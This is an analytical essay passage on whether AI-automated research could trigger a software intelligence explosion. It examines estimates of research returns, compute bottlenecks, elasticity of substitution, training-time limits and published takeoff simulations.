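One reason software efficiency would not become infinite by a fixed date is that it improves in rounds. AI researchers have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute anything. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Growth could still be extraordinarily fast. If efficiency starts at 10 and each round adds the square of its current value, it rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million.

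In a thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, computing speed doubles in two years, then AI researchers running on the faster computers double it again in one year, and again in six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would happen within four years, but the researchers would eventually have to design and build new computers in days, then seconds, then practically no time at all.

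Training time sets a similar limit on software. With r = 2 in the table, the tenth doubling takes eight days, while training a leading model takes months. To keep to that schedule, a laboratory would need much shorter training runs, several doublings from each run, or improvements that don't require a new model. In their Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that training time would slow progress, but suggest that better algorithms could keep shortening the runs. However, a laboratory that uses a tenfold efficiency gain to train a model in a tenth of the time cannot also use that gain to make the model more capable.

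### Estimates of r

In most fields φ seems to be well below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, shows that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep up steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite this finding and report the same pattern for software, for which they cite Eth and Davidson and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

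The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas come to a similar conclusion about AI. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Smith counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is some evidence, since a lower φ means a lower r, but it isn't conclusive. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases in the table, because φ is 0.5 in each, yet progress accelerates in two of them. The outcome depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to compensate.

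Researchers can estimate r without separating φ and λ. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the equation gives

r = growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research effort,

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, then r = log 3 ÷ log 3 = 1.

Eth and Davidson compared these two rates using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

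Neither growth rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Ho's 80 percent interval for software progress is 2- to 50-fold a year. Combining the slowest software progress with the fastest staff growth gives an r of about 0.6, and the opposite combination gives about 5.6. Headcount is also a crude measure of effort, since each researcher now has far more compute than a few years ago. Cunningham and colleagues prefer an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and AI labour, weighted by each one's share of a laboratory's spending, but the companies have not published those shares.

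Two corrections to the older estimates push r in opposite directions. The first raises it. Some of the estimates assumed that software improves 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Ho now thinks, the same research effort has produced more progress, so r is higher. Ho expects the estimates to rise several-fold, but the formula above raises them only about 2.1 times, the ratio of log 10 to log 3, so an r of 1 would become 2.1.

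The other correction is for gains from scaling up training compute. Some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow, without any further research. An estimate that credits all the improvement to researchers makes them look too productive and overstates what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which new algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated researchers could then invent far better algorithms and see no benefit until the laboratory bought more chips.

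A rough calculation suggests that the two corrections nearly cancel. In Forethought's comparison, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 months at constant compute instead of every 7. If the same proportion applied to all software progress, r would fall from 2.1 to about 1.1. This estimate deserves little weight, because the 13-month figure is based almost entirely on the switch to Transformers, and gains from better data may not depend on compute in the same way. The evidence led Ho to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, but still possible.

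### Reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to build better minds. He thought these returns might be high, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape-like ancestor's brain into a human one within a few million years, without foresight and with no sign that each step took enormously more selection than the one before. If improving brains had steeply diminishing returns, such a crude process should have stalled.

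Yudkowsky also warned against reading too much into historical trends such as Moore's law. The people improving the chips thought at the same speed throughout. If their thinking had sped up along with the chips, the trend would have looked quite different.

The growth equation already accounts for the point about Moore's law, since it lets labour grow with efficiency. The argument from evolution adds a possibility that the equation leaves out, that a smarter researcher may achieve things that no number of ordinary ones could. But evolution shows only that better brains were attainable, not how much research an engineer would need for each improvement, which is what φ measures.

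### Losses along the way

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to keep the process from running away. Lambert argues that a runaway loop needs models that keep improving themselves, improvements that keep getting bigger, and no loss of efficiency, and expects all three assumptions to break down. More agents working on a problem means more repetition, which corresponds to a low λ in the growth equation. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances, which corresponds to a low φ. Lambert quantifies neither effect, so they are reasons to expect a lower r but not to place it below 1.

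Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but how it looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in effective compute. A forecast of linear progress on the index may therefore be equivalent to a forecast that software efficiency will keep doubling every few months.

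Lambert worries more specifically that AI systems automate research that is too narrow. These systems are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow automation could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total compute needed falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Improving the same part further saves almost nothing, so more progress requires improving the other part. AI might also get much better at research without improving as fast at the messier tasks that matter to the rest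 of the economy.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, disputes the objection that self-improvement would produce only narrow gains. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both turned out to be useful almost everywhere. Patel also thinks researchers can measure general ability directly, for instance by how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Much recent progress came from better data, but the improvements in public datasets were mostly better filtering and synthetic text, which are ordinary machine-learning work that AI could take over.

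These examples show that a narrow measure can lead to a general discovery. But they are the well-known successes, and many methods that improved one benchmark never helped with anything else. Patel's reply weakens the argument that automated research must stay narrow, but it doesn't show how much general progress a given amount of automated research would bring.

### How strong the loop is today

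AI still does only part of the research, so doubling software efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. The loop produces a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in chips or human staff, if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1.

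One estimate puts r at 1, based on threefold yearly growth in both software efficiency and research effort. By the same estimate, doubling software efficiency raises capability by about 4.5 points on the ECI. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

One estimate of the actual figure compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what is needed for software gains to compound.

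That result depends on uncertain estimates. If software improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent, and the loop is too weak at either rate of software improvement. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

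The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the loop much further below the threshold, calculating that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which that shortfall corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

If r is 1 and doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over the 16 points since February 2025, research effort would have risen about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. This is well below what Anthropic's engineers reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam's conclusion is plausible if AI has helped researchers much less than the engineers believe, or if r is well below 1. But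 it is uncertain, because the same model gives a strength above 1 with other defensible inputs.

In Smith's summary, Naam also supports the estimate by arguing that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that further progress will take exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign yet of acceleration. Garicano and Imas, who are also sceptical of an explosion, disagree that there is no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns are a real obstacle, but r already includes them, so they should not be counted again against a loop whose strength depends on r. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

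More fundamentally, Naam and Cunningham measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all of it. A weak loop today is good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but much weaker evidence about full automation, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to estimate the size of this effect. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. If AI labour made up all research spending, doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by a factor of about 2 to 4, and the loop's strength would be 1 to 2 even with r = 1. If AI labour made up half of the spending, the strength would be 0.5 to 1.

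The companies do not publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1 percent or less. The rest of a laboratory's research budget pays for people and experiments, and automation can replace the people more easily than the experiments.

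## Whether research compute holds software back

Jones's growth equation has a single research input, labour. An AI laboratory also needs research compute to test ideas. If its stock of chips is fixed, better software can multiply its AI researchers, but they must all share the same chips for their experiments. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

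### Combining researchers and chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace labour in the growth equation with research effort, F, which combines the two inputs:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is research compute, L is labour, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

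Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so research effort is also 1. The laboratory then automates its research, and labour rises to 100 while compute stays at 1.

- With σ = 0.5, F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2.
- With σ = 1, F = √100 = 10.
- With σ = 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

The gap between these cases is tiny for small increases in labour and enormous for large ones:

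| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute sets a ceiling on research effort that no number of researchers can break through. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, so the supply of labour grows with software efficiency. They then derive the condition for explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips:

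| Elasticity | Condition | In terms of r (if φ is below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r must exceed 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough |

In the last case, research effort approaches its ceiling, and adding more AI researchers contributes almost nothing. Growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier to find. If that were true, a human team of constant size could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

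These conditions describe the long run. A σ slightly below 1 rules out an endless explosion but still allows a large burst. At σ = 0.83, research effort could rise up to 32-fold. The pace of progress would rise less if researchers get in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, 32 times the effort gives about 5.7 times the pace.

### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the way laboratories respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on σ:

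ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rises by about σ percent, so the slope of this relationship is an estimate of σ.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job postings and salary websites. Compute prices were the rental rates for the GPUs each firm was probably using. Headcounts came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff.

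Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute in raw operations, which implies that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. But researchers may need larger experiments as the leading models grow, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. In that version σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after the same allowance. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

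The same purchases can produce both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory triples its compute per employee. Compute now takes a larger share of its budget despite being cheaper, and σ is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6. Now suppose the largest training runs have also grown fourfold. A near-frontier experiment then needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. With three times the compute, the laboratory can run three-quarters as many of these experiments per employee. That is a small drop for a doubling in price, which suggests that the laboratory has no good replacement for experiments, and σ by this measure is log(4/3) ÷ log 2, or about 0.4.

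Controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ from 2.58 to near zero. If raw compute were the right measure, the estimate should not have changed, so this counts against the figure of 2.58. It does little to support the figure near zero, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

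That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every firm and year. Once the calculation holds training compute constant, research compute cannot vary either, so only headcount can respond to prices. The estimate near zero therefore shows that headcount hardly changed with wages and chip prices at a given level of training compute. It gives no information about how many experiments the laboratories ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

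Later figures are far from one-third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The press report may have counted many experiments as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both listed their shares. Using the wrong fraction changes only the constant in the equation if the true fraction has stayed the same, but it biases the result if the true fraction has drifted over the years. The laboratories have not published the figures needed to check.

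Other problems include the small number of firms and the possibility that laboratories' own hiring pushed up the wages they were responding to. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. That seems right, since the data are compatible with a σ above or below 1.

### The case for a bottleneck

Sceptics argue that compute limits software progress because machine learning is an experimental subject. Researchers cannot reliably predict which ideas will improve a model, so they have to test them, and tests use compute. Better planning saves some of that compute, but only until the experiments are about as efficient as they can be. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows down however many AI researchers share the chips.

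Tom Davidson sets out this argument and then tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI make the argument more precise by using an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research is similar and the weights are equal, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 6-fold.

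Researchers' accounts give this view some support. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named potential bottlenecks that included compute for large experiments and the time experiments take. The interviews also left it unclear whether many small experiments could replace large ones.

The argument does not even need a σ below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about 3-fold. They guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so growth in research effort is a weighted average of the first two rates. On a logarithmic scale,

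r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

With σ = 1 and a weight of two-thirds on compute, automation multiplies only the other input, which has a weight of one-third, so an explosion requires r to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but all of their estimates were below 3.

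Faster software progress would raise r, but perhaps not enough. If software improves 10-fold a year, as Ho later estimated, the same calculation gives an r of about 2, and reaching 3 would take an improvement of more than 30-fold a year. The calculation also leaves out research done outside the leading companies, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r.

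Forecasts that ignore experiments may therefore overestimate the chance of a software intelligence explosion. One occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out the compute for their experiments.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson's general answer is that compute should be easier to replace in AI research than machines are in a factory. He also doubts that the manufacturing estimates are a reliable guide, because the ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies only about twofold. The table of research effort shows that doubling labour has nearly the same effect at every value of σ, multiplying effort by 1.33 to 1.46. A function that fits such data could be badly wrong about a 10,000-fold increase.

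Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over long periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that very fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. The manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher matched the best employee instead of the median one.

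#### Cheaper experiments

A more fundamental reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with software efficiency. Because the production function has constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1 again.

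This reply fails if useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. Better software makes experiments and the leading models more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

Forethought gives the same two answers that Davidson gave Josephson. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Second, software progress has apparently not slowed, as it should have if near-frontier experiments were essential. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than a decade ago.

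The historical answer is good evidence against a σ near zero, because then no growth in staff could have made up for fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7. The leading laboratories took a growing share of the world's chips, so each lost fewer experiments than the world total suggests. Some innovations also became more valuable as training runs grew, so measured software progress could have stayed steady even if researchers found fewer new ideas.

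#### Better experiments

With far more thinking available, a laboratory could also choose its experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and catch bugs before they waste a run. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, need few compute-heavy experiments. Forethought points out that the bottleneck argument works only if compute limits every route to better AI, so one route without that limit would be enough for an explosion. Davidson ranks this as roughly the most important of his replies.

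AI agents have not been very good at using limited compute efficiently so far. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can improve machine-learning methods, normally gave agents three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In one experiment, five agents could instead divide the compute from the first two runs among experiments of any size. Their results generally got worse, even though they could still have chosen to do the two full runs.

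*ResearchGym* (2026) also found little benefit from larger budgets. Its agents made most of their progress early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. They spent much of the remaining compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. These agents were limited more by their judgement than by their compute. Both tests date from the first half of 2026, and agents have improved since then. The tests show that AI researchers must learn to use compute well, and that having many of them does not guarantee this skill.

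#### Speed limits

Another of Davidson's more important arguments is that a low σ implies implausibly low limits on how much faster algorithms could improve. With equal weights, the limit is 2-fold at σ = 0.5, 4-fold at 0.67, 32-fold at 0.83 and about 100-fold at 0.87. After talking to AI researchers about what trillions of maximally intelligent researchers could do if they arrived today, he finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

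This argument depends on intuition, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the limit is low. The limits also depend heavily on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, the limit at σ = 0.83 falls from 32-fold to about 8-fold. Anyone confident that the true limit is above 30 would then have to put σ even closer to 1.

Commenters on the note have argued from history against a low σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and the labour devoted to leading AI research by perhaps three or four. If σ were low, labour would now take nearly all research spending. With a σ of 0.71, and compute starting at half of research spending, a 10⁸-fold rise in compute and a 1,000-fold rise in labour should have cut compute's share to about 1 percent. Ho and Whitfill put the actual share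 at 59 to 75 percent.

This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, and Davidson agreed that it moved him further away from a low value. The evidence is much weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, since their number has not risen by orders of magnitude. One commenter also imagined a laboratory with OpenAI's computers but staff who think at a tenth of the speed. That laboratory would presumably make much slower progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ran out at exactly the speed of today's human researchers. But real researchers constantly ask for more compute, which suggests that experiments already limit them to some extent.

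Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must keep growing along with the models they are meant to improve. The evidence from past discoveries is mixed, since the Transformer took very little compute to find and the Chinchilla correction took a great deal.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines it as a rise in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware. He also expects bottlenecks to matter little in the early stages, because he thinks the predictions for σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 stay close until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But they diverge well before then. With equal weights, a 1,000-fold rise in labour gives 10 times the research effort at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. At 100,000-fold, the figures are about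 20 and 316.

### Waiting for results

Time would limit research even with unlimited chips. Each step of a training run depends on the result of the previous one, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one indefinitely. Trammell (2026) calls this constraint serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Faster chips or better training methods can reduce it, but adding researchers can't do so directly.

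Suppose an experiment takes 22 hours and people then need three days to interpret the result and prepare the next one, so a full cycle takes 94 hours. AI researchers who did the human part instantly would cut the cycle to 22 hours, making each line of research about 4 times faster. Any further speedup would require shortening the experiment itself.

Shorter experiments usually have to use less compute. If a full training run takes 90 days, an experiment with 1 percent of its compute takes about 22 hours on the same chips. A laboratory could instead run a hundred such experiments side by side, each on 1 percent of the chips, but each would then take 90 days. With a fixed stock of hardware, running more experiments at once makes each one slower.

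Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and its *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes three months as a typical length for a new run. If each model has to finish training before it can help with the next, that allows four generations a year. To meet Davidson's definition of an explosion, each generation would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last. Two-week runs would allow 26 generations a year, and a gain of about 56 percent each time would be enough.

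Trammell treats waiting as part of a wider problem of dividing up research. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage. Trammell instead assumes that only so many can work together productively at any moment, and that "parallelization technology", such as software for coordinating teams of agents, gradually raises that limit.

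The outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

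Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. They are also much more alike, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, but nobody has good data on what would happen after that.

### Experiments on the bottleneck

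In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had learned most of what they could from theory and historical data, and should start running experiments. To measure the compute bottleneck, they suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher innovates. They also proposed testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from data.

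Patel and Han have since run an experiment on data, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the evidence they wanted, with laboratories giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the answers would reveal little about σ, because doubling one input has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 2. An experiment with AI agents could vary labour 100-fold, which is enough to distinguish between those values.

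Several recent projects provide parts of such an experiment. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an AI agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) holds compute fixed, at 40 GPU-hours on a single H100, and compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. A separate agent writes all the code, so the comparison mainly tests judgement. This could show how much more can be achieved with the same compute when experiments are chosen better.

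METR (2026) is the closest thing to a finished study. It adds together the costs of AI use, experiments and human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that people spend very roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each further 1 percent improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, METR made a preliminary estimate that people achieve more per dollar than agents once the budget exceeds a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. This comparison measures total cost and does not show how well labour can replace compute.

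Trammell proposes studying coordination by giving the same task to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period. The experimenters could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. NanoGPT suits all these experiments because each run takes little compute. But the experiments could only show that agents need little compute to improve a small model, not whether the improvements would work in a large one. As Ho and Whitfill point out, testing that at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

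## How large and how fast the models say an acceleration would be

Nobody has measured how much extra AI researchers would speed up software progress, so forecasters estimate each part of the process and calculate the combined effect. Their simulations link hardware, software and automation in a feedback loop and advance in small time steps. Since most of the inputs are uncertain, they usually run a simulation many times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values, and count how often each outcome occurs.

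### From investment to automation and back

Several later models build on one that Tom Davidson drafted in 2023 and discussed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI programmed it and put it online, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The loop works like this:

1. Companies invest in chips, which adds to the stock of compute.
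2. Developers use part of that compute for training, and better software raises the effective compute they get from it.
3. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, including the tasks involved in designing chips and improving software.
4. AI does those research tasks alongside people. Research effort depends on the share of tasks AI has taken over, the compute that runs it and the compute available for experiments.
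5. A growth equation like Jones's turns research effort into better software and chips, and the loop starts again.

The length of takeoff depends heavily on the effective compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do 20 percent of them. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If automation raises growth to 20-fold in the second year and 50-fold in the third, crossing it takes three years (10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000).

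With Davidson's own inputs, his model predicts AGI in 2040. AI crosses the gap in about three years and, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that updating those inputs moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 2040 forecast is therefore outdated, though newer models still use much of the same loop. Davidson's model assumes that capabilities rise continuously with effective compute, so its smooth path is not evidence against a sudden jump.

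*GATE* uses the same kind of gap. If AI can do a share f₀ of tasks when effective compute is C₀, and all of them when it reaches T, then in between

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) ÷ log(T/C₀).

With f₀ at 20 percent and a 10,000-fold gap, AI can do 60 percent of tasks once effective compute has risen 100-fold. A wider gap makes automation more gradual.

GATE models the economics in more detail. In the model, the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and about 30 percent of existing compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year. GATE models research as spending, so AI speeds up research by enlarging the economy that pays for it. It has no separate loop in which AI systems do research to improve their own software, so it is a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion.

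With median inputs, GATE puts AGI in 2034. By default, it assumes a planner who invests for everyone's long-term benefit and knows in advance how automation will go. Real investors capture only part of the benefits and don't know the future, so they would probably invest less. Users can switch on settings that account for both.

### A software explosion on fixed hardware

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company and holds compute fixed from then on. By definition, the AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The simulation then needs four inputs:

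| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is how many doublings in the pace of progress come from each doubling of parallel labour. If it is 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress about 23 percent faster.

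Five AI researchers estimated the initial speed-up in two ways. Their estimates of the total imply that software progress would be about 10 times faster, while their separate estimates for each source of speed-up imply 28 times faster. A simple growth model gives 15 times faster. In that model, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold (30^0.3), and having them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold (30^0.5). Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, 8 times, as their median estimate, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

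The estimate of r starts at 1.4, based on Epoch AI's data on computer vision. It is doubled to 2.8 because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper, then raised to 4 to include post-training. Three further adjustments lower it to 3 because research compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because software will have moved closer to its limits by then.

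The first of these reductions looks too small. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weight, so if both had been growing at the same rate, holding compute fixed would halve r. They cut r by only a quarter because the number of near-frontier experiments has not been growing. Halving r at that step and keeping the later reductions in proportion would give a final median of about 0.8, so the typical simulation would slow down from the start.

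The second has better support. It comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one measure and every 16 months by another that better reflects fixed hardware. The ratio of these doubling times is 0.56. Forethought's separate comparison for language models, with doubling times of 7 and 13 months, gives a ratio of 0.54.

### The distance to the limits

Software cannot improve forever, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator do a top scientist's work. To estimate how much room for improvement is left, Davidson and Houlden assume that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and that training the first AI to automate all AI research will take about 10²⁸. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six.

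They then list ways in which AI might learn more efficiently than people do:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| No need to meet the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
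| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

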